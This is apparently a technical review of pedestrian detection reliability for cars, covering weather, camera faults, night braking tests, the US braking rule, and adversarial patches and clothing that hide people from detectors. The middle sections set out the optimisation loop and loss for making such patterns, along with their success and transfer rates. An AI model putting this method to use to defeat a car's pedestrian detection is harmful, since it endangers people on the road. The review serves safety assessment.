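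*Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a detector that combines camera and LiDAR on KITTI-C, a driving dataset with synthetic weather. It then tests the detector without retraining on DENSE, which contains real bad weather, and concludes that the method generalises. This kind of test can show whether the method that performs best in synthetic fog also performs best in real fog. That helps an engineer choose a detector, but a safety case needs the actual miss rate, because the best detector in real fog may still miss far more people than its synthetic score implied.

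### Scratches, dirt and ageing

Fog lies between the camera and the pedestrian, and it eventually clears. A scratch on the lens goes wherever the car goes. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, sort camera faults into five groups:

- variation in manufacture, such as a lens slightly out of line with the sensor
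- change over time, such as ageing electronics or a deteriorating lens
- use, such as scratches, dirt or a knock that moves the camera
- environment, such as extreme temperature or low light
- interaction with the rest of the car, such as distortion by a curved windscreen or an unstable power supply

They give each fault two or three states ("normal", "low" and "high" for scratches) and list the possible combinations within each group. Each row of the resulting tables supplies the conditions for a requirement. In their example, which extends one from Gauerhof and colleagues, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it, in their correct position, under all the conditions in row 1, where the camera has no faults.

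This produces many bounded claims. The five tables have 252 rows in total, and faults can occur together, as when an old camera sits behind a dirty windscreen. Combining one row from each table gives about 81 million conditions. Nobody can test all of those, so an engineer would have to justify testing a much smaller selection. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave that to future work.

A subtler problem is that the states are defined by their effect on the detector. A "low" scratch is one that the detector can tolerate, and a "high" scratch is one that impairs detection, so a claim that the detector copes with low scratches is true by definition. The claim would be testable if the states were defined physically, for instance by the scratch's area and position on the lens.

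The framework also leaves out faults that only slow the camera down or make it drop frames, because these do not alter the remaining images. Such faults still matter for braking, because Gauerhof and colleagues allow a miss in no more than one frame in five, and a dropped frame has the same effect as a missed detection. Another part of the safety case would have to cover them.

The table lists "malicious attacks" among the interactions with the rest of the car, with two possible states, false and true. The "true" state covers every pattern an attacker might choose, so a single test of it would establish very little.

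Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a method but do not measure how any of these faults affects detection. Some of the danger follows from geometry, however. A water drop on the windscreen in front of the camera covers the same part of every frame. A pedestrian on a collision course with the car also stays in nearly the same part of the frame if neither changes speed or direction. For example, if the car travels at 40 km/h and the pedestrian steps out from the side at 5 km/h, the pedestrian stays about 7 degrees off the car's path and appears larger as the car approaches. A drop in that spot could hide them until it is too late to brake, even if it covers only a few percent of the frame.

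Such a drop would seem nearly harmless in a test on separate images, because most pedestrians in those images stand outside the area it covers. Measuring its effect properly requires video of a complete approach, with the same drop in place throughout.

### Production cars at night

Track tests use a whole car and a moving mannequin. Many focus on darkness, which matters because about 77% of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night, according to *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a study by the American motoring association AAA. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, cite crash data in which automatic pedestrian braking reduced police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27% but had no such benefit on unlit roads at night.

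Kidd and Spivey work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates cars for American buyers and introduced a night test of pedestrian automatic braking in 2022. Of the first 23 vehicles tested, four earned the top rating and more than half got a basic score or no credit (IIHS, *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, 2022).

Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, analysed 5,894 IIHS trials with 212 vehicles. By day, the average system could brake in time at closing speeds below 67 km/h. At night with low beams the limit fell to 49 km/h, but with high beams it was the same as by day. This is good evidence that the lack of light causes the drop, because the testers could change only the headlights.

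Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues removed every trial in which the car did not brake automatically. The speeds they report therefore describe only how well cars brake when they react, which makes the analysis weak evidence about misses.

AAA included those failures. Its testers drove four cars at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin that crossed the road at walking pace. At night they used low beams and no street lighting. They ran each condition five times, first with the mannequin in its standard clothes and then in a high-visibility outfit of fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material, which sends headlight beams back towards the car. The table gives the number of runs out of five in which the car avoided the mannequin.

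| Car | Day, standard | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

In AAA's 2019 test, the same four models hit the mannequin in all 16 night runs without giving a warning. Avoiding it in 12 of 20 is a big improvement, but five runs per condition don't establish much about any single car. The Camry avoided the mannequin in all five night runs when it wore standard clothes, yet at 95% confidence the car's true failure rate could be as high as 45%.

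### Reflective clothing

AAA's totals suggest that high-visibility clothing helps slightly at night, from 12 runs to 13. But the Accord braked in three of the five runs with standard clothes and in none of the five with the high-visibility outfit that road workers wear. Taken alone, this could be luck. If the clothing made no difference, all three runs with braking would fall in the standard group about one time in twelve.

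Kidd and Spivey had already found something similar with another Honda. They tested three 2023 SUVs at night in 167 trials, also at 40 km/h. The crosswalks had either no street lighting, 10 lux or 20 lux, which is the level the US highway authority recommends. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips around the limbs and joints. Strips in these positions help human drivers recognise a walking person.

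The Subaru Forester avoided the mannequin in all but one of its 53 trials, and the exception involved the strips. The Honda CR-V collided in 84% of its trials. Where there was street lighting, it slowed for the mannequin in black or white, but it never slowed for the jacket or the strips. The Mazda CX-5 collided in 88% of trials. With low beams, its average reduction in speed before impact was:

| Clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
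|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| White | about 34% | about 34% | about 34% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the dark, the jacket helped the Mazda but made the Honda fail, so these results do not support a general rule about reflective clothing. Both cars did badly with the strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may register bright strips on black cloth as separate pieces instead of one human figure. They also point out that real workwear puts the strips on fluorescent material, which might help the systems register a single figure. In AAA's later test, the Accord still failed to respond to such clothing at night.

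The collision rates depend partly on the test procedure. The testers ran up to three trials of each combination and stopped early when a car showed a clear pattern, so the rates don't weight difficult and easy conditions equally. Because the three vehicles behaved so differently, Kidd and Spivey reported only descriptive statistics. The most important finding, that ordinary safety clothing can keep a production car from braking, doesn't depend on the exact rates.

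These failures are accidental, like those caused by fog and scratches, because nobody designed the clothes to fool a detector. A safety case that assumes there are no attackers must still account for them, especially since road workers are likely to be standing in the road at night. An attacker who wanted the Accord not to brake for them at night could apparently just wear the workwear, without computing an adversarial pattern. A claim that the Accord's braking works at night whatever a pedestrian is wearing would already be false.

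### From a collision back to the detector

A track test measures whether the car hits the mannequin, which depends on more than the detector. AAA's daytime runs with the Tesla show this most clearly. With the mannequin in standard clothes, the car gave a warning at least 23 metres away in all five runs, so it had evidently detected something, but it never braked automatically. AAA's drivers released the accelerator after each warning, as the test required, and the electric motor slowed the car. AAA calls this sufficient to avoid impact, but in two of the five runs the car hit the mannequin at about 26 km/h.

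The Malibu's results show that the outcome can also change after braking begins. In two night runs it started to brake at almost the same distance from the mannequin, 8.8 and 8.9 metres. In the first run it braked less hard and hit the mannequin at 35 km/h. In the second it stopped 1.2 metres short. A fault in the brake control could explain the difference, or the system may have lost track of the mannequin partway through braking. AAA's records of warnings, distances and speeds aren't enough to tell which happened.

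Detection must also come early enough for the car to stop. A car braking at 1 g from 40 km/h needs about 6.3 metres. The Accord warned its driver at 17 to 18 metres by day, but at night it warned at 7 to 11 metres or not at all. Its detector may have found the mannequin in many of the later frames and still been too late, yet a miss rate over single images would count those frames as successes.

Track results therefore support claims about the car, such as "at 40 km/h on a dry road by day, this model avoids an adult mannequin crossing at walking pace with probability at least p". To support a claim about the detector, the manufacturer would have to record the detector's boxes and scores during the same runs. Those records would also show how often missing the pedestrian in a frame leads to a collision, which an image dataset can't show.

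The use of mannequins also limits the claim. Testing organisations use standard mannequins, and Kidd and Spivey worry that this encourages manufacturers to build systems that work mainly on those mannequins, much as a developer might train a detector on the same fog that a benchmark uses. These tests don't support claims about rain either, because AAA used dry asphalt and Kidd and Spivey varied only the lighting and the clothing.

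### The US braking rule

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in 2024, requires all new light vehicles to brake automatically for pedestrians. The systems must detect pedestrians in daylight and at night, according to *NHTSA finalizes emergency braking rule for cars and light trucks* (Fleet Maintenance). In one test, a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction. An amendment later that year corrected an error in that scenario (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) gives 45 mph (72 km/h) as the highest speed at which a car must intervene for a pedestrian, far above the 40 km/h used in the AAA and IIHS clothing tests.

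Large manufacturers currently have until September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to give them until September 2031. The public can still comment on the proposal and the 2029 date stands for now, although the title of the announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In the agency's preliminary tests, cars from model year 2025 had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users. A court challenge to the rule has been on hold since February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

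NHTSA's announcement mentions neither rain nor clothing. Kidd and Spivey want testing organisations to vary what the mannequin wears, and AAA wants regulators to add high-visibility clothing to their night tests. If a test uses only the standard outfit, a car with the Accord's weakness could pass once its ordinary night braking improves and still fail to brake for a road worker in high-visibility clothing.

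## Laboratory experiments with printed patches and clothing

In AAA's tests, high-visibility clothing for road workers kept a car from braking. Since 2019, researchers have been designing patterns to hide people from detectors, first on cardboard and later on clothing. Most of this work concerns surveillance cameras, and the physical tests usually take place within a few metres of the camera. A separate, smaller literature covers tests in traffic scenes.

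### How a hiding pattern is found

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, described a procedure that much later work builds on. A computer starts with a square of random colours and repeats four steps:

1. Run the detector on photographs of people to locate them.
2. Place the current pattern on each person, after slightly changing its size, angle, brightness and contrast at random and adding some noise.
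3. Run the detector again and record its remaining confidence that somebody is there.
4. Calculate how each pixel of the pattern affects that score, and shift every pixel a little in the direction that lowers it.

Step 4 uses the same calculus that trains a neural network to fit images, but it adjusts only the pattern and leaves the network fixed.

The quantity to be lowered has three parts. For a pattern p,

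total(p) = S(p) + a × V(p) + b × N(p)

S(p) = average, over photographs x and random changes t, of the highest detection score in x with t(p) placed on the people

V(p) = Σ over pixels (i, j) of √[ (p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))² ]

N(p) = Σ over pixels of the distance to the nearest printable colour

S is the highest detection score in the image, because one confident box is enough to detect a person. V measures roughness, which is zero for a square of one colour and greatest for a checkerboard of one-pixel squares. Cameras blur such fine detail, so a pattern that depends on it works only on a screen. N measures how far the colours are from those a printer can produce. The weights a and b set how much of the attack's on-screen strength to give up for a smoother, more printable pattern.

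The average in S makes a printed attack possible. A pattern tuned to a single photograph could stop working as soon as the wearer turned slightly or a cloud passed. Averaging over random changes, called expectation over transformation, favours patterns that work under most of them. The attacker minimises over the pattern, which they choose, and averages over the light, distance and pose, which they mostly can't control.

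### From a card to a T-shirt

Thys and colleagues made their patterns to fool YOLOv2, an early detector that finds objects in a single pass over the image. They pasted the patterns onto test photographs from INRIA, a collection of pedestrian pictures. Of the people YOLOv2 had detected in the original photographs, it still detected 26% with the most effective pattern and 87% with a square of random noise, so covering part of the body accounts for some of the misses.

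The patch's effect depended heavily on which detector score it was designed to lower. YOLOv2 estimates both whether a box contains any object and which class the object belongs to. Lowering only the object score left 26% of people detected. Lowering only the class score left 78% detected, and it tended to make the detector report some other kind of object instead. Lowering the product of the two scores produced a pattern that looked like a teddy bear, one of YOLOv2's classes.

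Thys and colleagues then printed a pattern about 40 cm square and filmed people holding it. They report that it seemed to work quite well if the person held it in the right position, but they give no counts, so the experiment's only measured results come from digital tests.

Unlike a flat card, a shirt wrinkles as its wearer walks. For *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues filmed people in a checkerboard shirt and used the movement of its corners to model how the cloth bends. They added these deformations to the random changes in step 2. For comparison, they made a second pattern without the cloth model and a third with the 2019 method, trained on their own videos. The table gives attack success rates against YOLOv2, the share of frames in which the attack succeeded.

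| Pattern on the shirt | Digital | Indoors | Outdoors | New places and people | All physical tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cloth model | 74% | 64% | 47% | 59% | 57% |
| Without cloth model | 48% | 39% | 36% | 34% | 37% |
| 2019 method | 24% | 19% | 17% | 17% | 18% |

At the threshold used in these tests, the detector found over 97% of people in normal clothes, so the shirts caused nearly all the misses. The physical test set had 928 frames from 24 videos. Frames from the same video resemble each other, so the cloth model's 11-point advantage outdoors is imprecise. But the cloth model did better in every column, so its advantage is unlikely to be just luck.

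The shirt worked well up to about 4 metres away and 20 degrees from head-on. At 30 degrees, part of the pattern was out of view and the success rate dropped sharply. The success rate fell to 32% when the wearer sat down.

### Patterns over whole garments

An adversarial patch printed on the chest doesn't work against a camera behind the wearer. Repeating the patch across the garment helps only partly, because the camera then captures fragments of several copies. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, instead trained a generator to produce a continuous texture in which any large enough piece works as an attack.

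Three people wore the clothes and turned slowly in a circle 2 metres from the camera, once indoors and once outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. The T-shirt designed for YOLOv2 hid its wearer in 74% of cases, averaged over nine confidence thresholds, against 9% for random colours. It worked almost every time from the front and the back but less well from the side, where less of the cloth is visible. Success also depended heavily on the amount of cloth, as a skirt hid its wearer 29% of the time and a dress 89%.

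Clothes printed with adversarial patterns are conspicuous, so Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, restricted the pattern to the colours and blocky shapes of digital camouflage. They optimised it on a 3D model of a person in a T-shirt and trousers, randomly bending both the cloth and the body. In a survey of 93 people, the camouflage scored 4.9 out of 7 for naturalness, compared with 5.1 and 6.1 for two ordinary designs.

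Against Faster R-CNN, the camouflage succeeded in 99% of digital tests and in 86% of the 192 physical frames, which were filmed from 3 metres away with three actors. Random camouflage never succeeded, and camouflage optimised without modelling the bending succeeded 19% of the time. This is the clearest evidence that modelling the deformation matters, because the comparison used the same people and detector.

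In *AdvTiles*, the current version of this approach, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) build the camouflage from small square tiles and optimise both the tiles and their arrangement. They report an average success rate of 86.2% across detectors. Most of their measurements are digital and use a rendered person placed on street photographs from the nuScenes driving dataset, some altered to show rain, dusk or night.

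On YOLOv5, AdvTiles succeeded 97.5% of the time and the 2023 camouflage 73.6%. A patch made with the 2019 method succeeded 12.6% of the time, about the same as random camouflage. When the team repeated older patterns over the entire outfit, the 2019 patch rose to 62% and two others reached 97%, nearly matching AdvTiles. Much of the progress since 2019 therefore seems to come from covering more of the wearer. The main advantage of AdvTiles over the best repeated patterns is that it looks more ordinary.

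In the physical test, attacks using AdvTiles clothing succeeded more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The paper's main text does not give the number of wearers.

### Why printed patterns do worse than digital ones

The attacks' success rate fell from 74% to 57% for the T-shirt and from 99% to 86% for the 2023 camouflage when the researchers moved from simulation to real cloth. The image then differs from the optimised pattern because inks and fabric alter the colours, the cloth folds, an arm covers part of the pattern, and daylight is unlike any lighting in the simulation.

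Distance also makes printed patches less effective. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* attributes this to the mixing of colours. If a print spans 80 pixels in the image at 3 metres, it spans only 11 at Feifel and colleagues' braking distance of 22 metres. Each pixel then blends a block of the pattern that was about seven pixels wide at 3 metres, and any finer detail is lost.

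This explains the smoothness term. With less smoothing, the success rate of Xu and colleagues' attack rose from 74% to 82% in digital tests but fell from 57% to 51% in physical tests. A pattern that does better digitally can therefore do worse when printed, so a digital result is weak evidence about printed clothes unless someone has also tested the print.

The AdvTiles results show the effect of distance in digital tests:

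| Pattern | 3 m | 4.5 m | 6 m | 7.5 m | 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTiles | 96% | 94% | 93% | 72% | 61% |
| 2023 camouflage | 65% | 41% | 42% | 34% | 29% |
| Random camouflage | 17% | 24% | 30% | 30% | 32% |

The detector missed more people in random camouflage as they moved away, so some of the misses counted as successes at 9 metres were not caused by the attack. The advantage of AdvTiles over random camouflage shrank with distance, from 79 points to 29. At 9 metres the 2023 camouflage did no better than random camouflage.

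Controls also matter in tests of other sensors. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports that clothing designed to defeat a thermal camera succeeded in 80% of indoor images, compared with 27% for clothing with a random pattern and 7% for ordinary clothing. Comparing the designed clothing only with ordinary clothing would overstate the effect of the optimisation by about 20 percentage points.

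### Known and unknown detectors

Step 4 requires access to the detector's internal workings, because the computer has to trace the score back to each pixel. An attack that uses this access is called white-box. An attacker without it can make a pattern for another detector they have access to and hope that it also works on the target. This is called a transferred attack, and it is more realistic when a car's manufacturer keeps its model secret.

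Hu and colleagues (2022) tested transfer with real clothes. Each row of the table is a garment and each column is a detector, so the white-box results lie on the diagonal. Mask R-CNN is closely related to Faster R-CNN.

| Garment made for | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | 52% | 70% | 1% | 4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 62% | 24% | 93% | 85% |
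| Mask R-CNN | 55% | 36% | 87% | 86% |

Patterns transfer well between related detectors, but transfer between detector families depends on which family the pattern was made for. Clothes made for YOLOv2 hid people from Faster R-CNN 0% of the time, while clothes made for Faster R-CNN hid people from YOLOv2 62% of the time. The result of one transfer test is therefore a poor guide to the result of another.

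Attacks have since transferred better between detectors. An AdvTiles pattern made for YOLOv8 succeeded 97% of the time against FCOS, 76% against YOLOv5 and 63% against YOLO26, a 2026 detector. These are digital results the team selected as examples.

An attacker can also design a shirt to work against several detectors. In Xu and colleagues' digital tests, shirts designed for YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN alone worked against the other detector only 10% to 13% of the time. A shirt designed for both worked 53% of the time against YOLOv2 and 47% against Faster R-CNN, less often than shirts designed for each detector alone. Keeping a detector secret therefore makes an attack harder, but how much harder depends on how closely the detector resembles public ones.

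### Limits of the test designs

These experiments used very few people. Both clothing studies by Hu and colleagues used three wearers, all in their twenties. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), which tested one outfit against several defences, used two. Extracting hundreds of video frames does not make up for this, because the frames show the same few people in the same clothes. The results give little evidence of how well the clothes would work on children, wheelchair users or someone in an open coat.

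The short test distances are a more serious problem when applying these results to cars. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* tested its print at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and treats 1.5 metres as far range. A car at 40 km/h can't stop in 1.5 metres, so the detector's output no longer matters at that range. Recent work tested the thermal clothing at up to 12 metres, though the attack's success dropped quickly beyond 8, and *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) examines distances up to 20 metres.

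Distance alone is a poor measure of an attack's range, because the number of pixels on the pattern also depends on the camera. Xu and colleagues shrank their phone videos to 416 by 416 pixels, and the pattern was no longer clear beyond 7 metres. A camera with a longer lens or a sharper image might resolve the same shirt from much further away, so the short range of the early attacks does not show that cars are safe from them at longer distances.

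Image size can also favour the attacker. Hu and colleagues' pattern mainly defeated the part of YOLOv3 that handles people of a certain size, and the people in the original videos fell outside that range. For the YOLOv3 column in the table above, they therefore halved the size of the video frames before running the detector. The 70% on YOLOv3 describes people at a size that suits the attack, and a real camera would film them at that size only some of the time.

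Many of the physical results concern YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, which are about a decade old, but a detector's age seems to matter less than one might hope. In the digital tests of *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, patches made for each detector cut YOLOv2 to 1% of its clean score and the much newer YOLOv9 to 7%. Faster R-CNN, the oldest of the eight detectors, kept 28%. All of these are general-purpose public models, and none of the experiments used a detector from a production car.

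### What counts as a miss

Success rates are hard to compare across studies because each may count misses differently. Hu and colleagues' 2022 study counted a miss when no box overlapped the person with an IoU above 0.5. Under this rule, one huge box around the wearer and much of the room counts as a miss, even though the detector has evidently found something.

The 2023 study measured how much this matters, using digital tests on Faster R-CNN. The table gives success rates under four overlap rules:

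| Pattern | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 texture | 99.98% | 87% | 22% | 1% |
| 2023 camouflage | 99.5% | 99% | 99% | 95% |

The 2022 texture mostly made detection boxes inaccurate, while the printed camouflage prevented them from appearing. The 93% for Faster R-CNN in the transfer table is based on the strict overlap threshold of 0.5, which counts a badly placed box as a miss, so the share of wearers the detector missed entirely is probably much lower. The 86% for the printed camouflage is based on a threshold of 0.1, so it is much stronger evidence that the detector failed to find the person at all.

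Other differences are smaller but still change the figures. In their digital tests, Xu and colleagues counted a success only if the detector also found a person in normal clothes in the same frame, which rules out frames where it failed altogether. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, define success as the relative fall in a score:

attack success rate = 1 − (score under attack / clean score)

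If a detector finds 80% of people in ordinary clothes and 20% of people in adversarial ones, it misses 80% of people under attack, its detection rate has fallen by 75% in relative terms, and its miss rate has risen by 60 percentage points. A paper could report any of these three figures as the attack's success rate. The 80% miss rate is the most useful for a safety case, as long as it is reported with the 20% miss rate for ordinary clothes.

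Even with an agreed rule, shadows and camera angles always differ slightly between outdoor tests. Lian and colleagues tested 23 attacks on 48 detectors in a driving simulator, where the scene can be repeated exactly. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* uses a real camera but shows the patterns on a screen, with life-size cardboard figures in place of people. Both methods allow fairer comparisons between patterns but are less realistic, since neither a screen nor a simulated shirt wrinkles like cloth.

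### Refuting and establishing robustness

Most of these weaknesses matter little if the aim is to refute a claim of robustness. One such claim would be that Faster R-CNN finds at least 95% of people 3 metres away, whatever they wear. The printed camouflage hid its wearers in 165 of 192 frames. Three actors are too few to tell whether the camouflage's true success rate is 70% or 90%, but either rate would refute the claim. The researchers' choice of pattern doesn't weaken the refutation, because the claim covers every pattern.

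The refutation applies only to the conditions tested. A claim about people 20 metres away, or about a different detector, could still be true. Results from whole garments also do not refute a claim about prints up to 24 cm square, because the threat model is different.

A failed attack is much less informative. Suppose an engineer tests whether Faster R-CNN can be trusted by using the best garment available, the T-shirt made for YOLOv2. The detector finds the wearer in all 192 frames, at every confidence threshold. If the frames were independent, this would put the miss rate for this shirt below 1.6% with 95% confidence. Later results with the camouflage showed that this figure is far too low for clothing in general.

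A printed pattern can still fail in most frames when it was designed for the detector being tested. The camouflage optimised without accounting for how cloth bends was a white-box attack on Faster R-CNN, yet it succeeded in only 19% of frames. The low figure was due to a weakness in the attack, which the same team fixed, so it does not show that the detector copes with most such clothing.

The apparent limits on distance have moved in the same way. In 2020 the T-shirt worked well up to 4 metres. In 2026 AdvTiles still reached 93% at 6 metres, though only in digital tests. The 4-metre limit was specific to that T-shirt, so it can't be taken as the range of the threat.

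More failed attacks add some evidence of robustness, particularly if skilled people designed them for the detector in question and had time to improve them. But the number of failed attacks doesn't give the probability that a new attack will fail, because attackers don't choose patterns at random, and one with access to the detector would make a new pattern to defeat it. A manufacturer whose detector withstands ten published patterns can claim only that it withstands those ten, at the tested distances and in the tested light.

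## Patch tests under driving conditions

The clothes in the laboratory experiments mostly worked within a few metres of the camera. A car has to detect pedestrians much further away, and it films each one in dozens of frames, so missing one in a single frame may not matter. Both differences are reasons to expect patches to work less well in traffic, although the newest patches are designed to work on pedestrians who are moving and appear small in the image.

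### Boxes in the wrong place

Patches may also do less harm than the drop in average precision suggests. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues point out that a detector under attack often returns several partial boxes for one person, such as one around the head and another around the legs. Average precision falls if none of these boxes reaches the usual overlap of 0.5 with the person's true box. It also falls if the only box covers just the upper body. Cao and colleagues argue that a car would brake in either case because it has still detected someone ahead.

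Their stricter measure, the practical attack success rate (PASR), counts only complete disappearance. Let g be the reference box around a pedestrian in image x, and let D(x) be all the boxes that the detector returns once the patch is in place:

hidden(g) = 1 if IoU(g, d) = 0 for every box d in D(x), otherwise 0

success(x) = 1 if hidden(g) = 1 for at least one pedestrian in x, otherwise 0

PASR = (1/T) × Σ over images of success(x)

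T is the number of images in which the detector found at least one person before the attack. The reference boxes are the detector's output on the clean images, so people it missed there don't count.

The two kinds of score can give very different results for the same patch. T-SEA, a 2023 patch, cut Faster R-CNN's average precision to 53 when made for YOLOv2, while a random pattern left it at 83. By PASR, however, T-SEA succeeded in 26% of images and the random pattern in 23%. Most of T-SEA's effect on average precision came from badly placed boxes.

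### Results on driving images

The team also built an attack, P³A, to do well on PASR. It lowers a box's confidence and its overlap with the person at the same time. It also pads half of the training images so that people take up less of the frame, as they do in driving footage. The attacker has access to one detector and the INRIA photographs, which average about 630 by 650 pixels.

Cao and colleagues tested 11 detectors: eight that earlier patch studies had used (five YOLO versions from v2 to v4-tiny, YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD) and three newer ones (RT-DETRv2, YOLOv8 and YOLO11). Two of their nine datasets, INRIA and COCO, contain everyday photographs. The other seven contain driving images 1,200 to 1,920 pixels wide. These seven are less varied than unrelated datasets would be, because one consists of earlier frames from KITTI, another is a subset of BDD100K, and nuImages is closely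 related to nuScenes.

The table gives PASR for patches made on YOLOv2, averaged over the eight datasets other than INRIA.

| Detector tested | Random pattern | 2019 patch | T-SEA | P³A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (white-box) | 16% | 22% | 67% | 71% |
| YOLOv3 | 17% | 27% | 36% | 50% |
| YOLOv4 | 18% | 19% | 23% | 31% |
| YOLOv5 | 22% | 25% | 32% | 36% |
| Faster R-CNN | 23% | 32% | 26% | 47% |
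| SSD | 18% | 22% | 35% | 50% |

In these tests, the 2019 patch of Thys and colleagues is little more effective than a random pattern. P³A is clearly more effective, but against YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 it beats the random pattern by only about 13 points. Its results also depend a good deal on the detector used to train the patch. On driving images and detectors not used in training, P³A patches trained on SSD averaged 66%, while those trained on YOLOv4 averaged 45%. On the three newer detectors, the figures ranged from 34% to 52%, with no random pattern for comparison.

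### Counting images instead of people

PASR has biases of its own, and the largest comes from counting whole images. If a detector misses each of n pedestrians with probability q, independently, the chance that it misses at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If q were 10%, PASR would be 10% for images of one person, 41% for images of five and 65% for images of ten. The digital tests also put the patch on every person the detector had found, so they simulate an attack in which all of those people take part.

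When Cao and colleagues moved the P³A patch made with YOLOv2 from INRIA to driving images, the share of people without a well-fitting box fell from 61% to 53%, as one would expect if patches work less well on small figures, but PASR rose from 28% to 48%. PASR probably rose because street scenes often contain several people, many of them tiny, and a detector can easily miss one of those when any pattern covers the chest. PASR gives a pedestrian 80 metres away the same weight as one 8 metres away, which may also be why the random pattern scores as high as it does.

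Cao and colleagues justify counting per image by arguing that missing one critical pedestrian may keep a car from braking. They cite the US braking rule, which requires a car to pass every run of a mandated test. But that test puts one mannequin in the car's path, while PASR counts pedestrians anywhere in the image.

In crowds the measure can err the other way and miss a successful attack, because a box around a neighbour cancels the success if it touches the edge of the hidden person's box. The study also did not test whether a car would brake for a box that covers only part of a person. A camera-only system that estimates distance from box height could place a pedestrian much too far away if the box covers only the head.

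### A print filmed from a moving car

In the filmed test with the A4 print, the volunteer wore the print on the chest while a car drove the 20 metres towards them at about 7 km/h. A phone inside the car recorded at 30 frames per second. The team then looked for the longest unbroken stretch in which the detector returned no box for the volunteer.

| Patch | Frames | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch | 12 | 0.40 |
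| NAP (2021) | 5 | 0.17 |
| T-SEA | 9 | 0.30 |
| P³A | 69 | 2.30 |

P³A's long gap in detection, on the small detector YOLOv4-tiny, came in roughly the last 4 metres. Covering 20 metres at that speed takes about 10 seconds, or 300 frames, so the detector must have found the person at least a few times on the way.

Whether the gap is dangerous depends on speed. At 7 km/h a car can stop within half a metre once the brakes act, so losing the pedestrian at 4 metres could cause a collision in a car park or a slow queue. At 40 km/h the car covers the last 4 metres in about a third of a second, too late to stop, so the danger depends on how well the patch works beyond the braking distance of about 6 metres. Cao and colleagues concentrated on close range because they consider attacks at longer distances unlikely to cause much risk, but for a faster car the braking distance suggests that longer-range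 attacks matter more.

The comparison between patches is useful because the car, camera, road and volunteer stayed the same. However, one volunteer and one road are too few to estimate a success rate.

### Moving pedestrians in reconstructed streets

Much of the work from 2026 still measures attacks by average precision. TriPatch, the patch in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, is designed to lower confidence, push boxes off the person, and make overlapping boxes delete one another during non-maximum suppression. Displacing boxes lowers average precision whether or not the detector misses the person, so Cao and colleagues' objection applies to TriPatch's digital scores. The patch's physical test took place too close to the camera to provide much evidence about driving.

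In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) test patches in conditions closer to traffic, but they don't measure the effect on pedestrians separately. They place a patch in the middle of every object in a photograph and average the result over all classes. On COCO, three detectors averaged 28 mAP with the patch and 50 with a plain white square, so covering the object probably accounts for part of the loss. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, they put the patches on trucks, whose flat sides suit a flat pattern. Their real-world tests include people, but they show only pictures and report no success rates.

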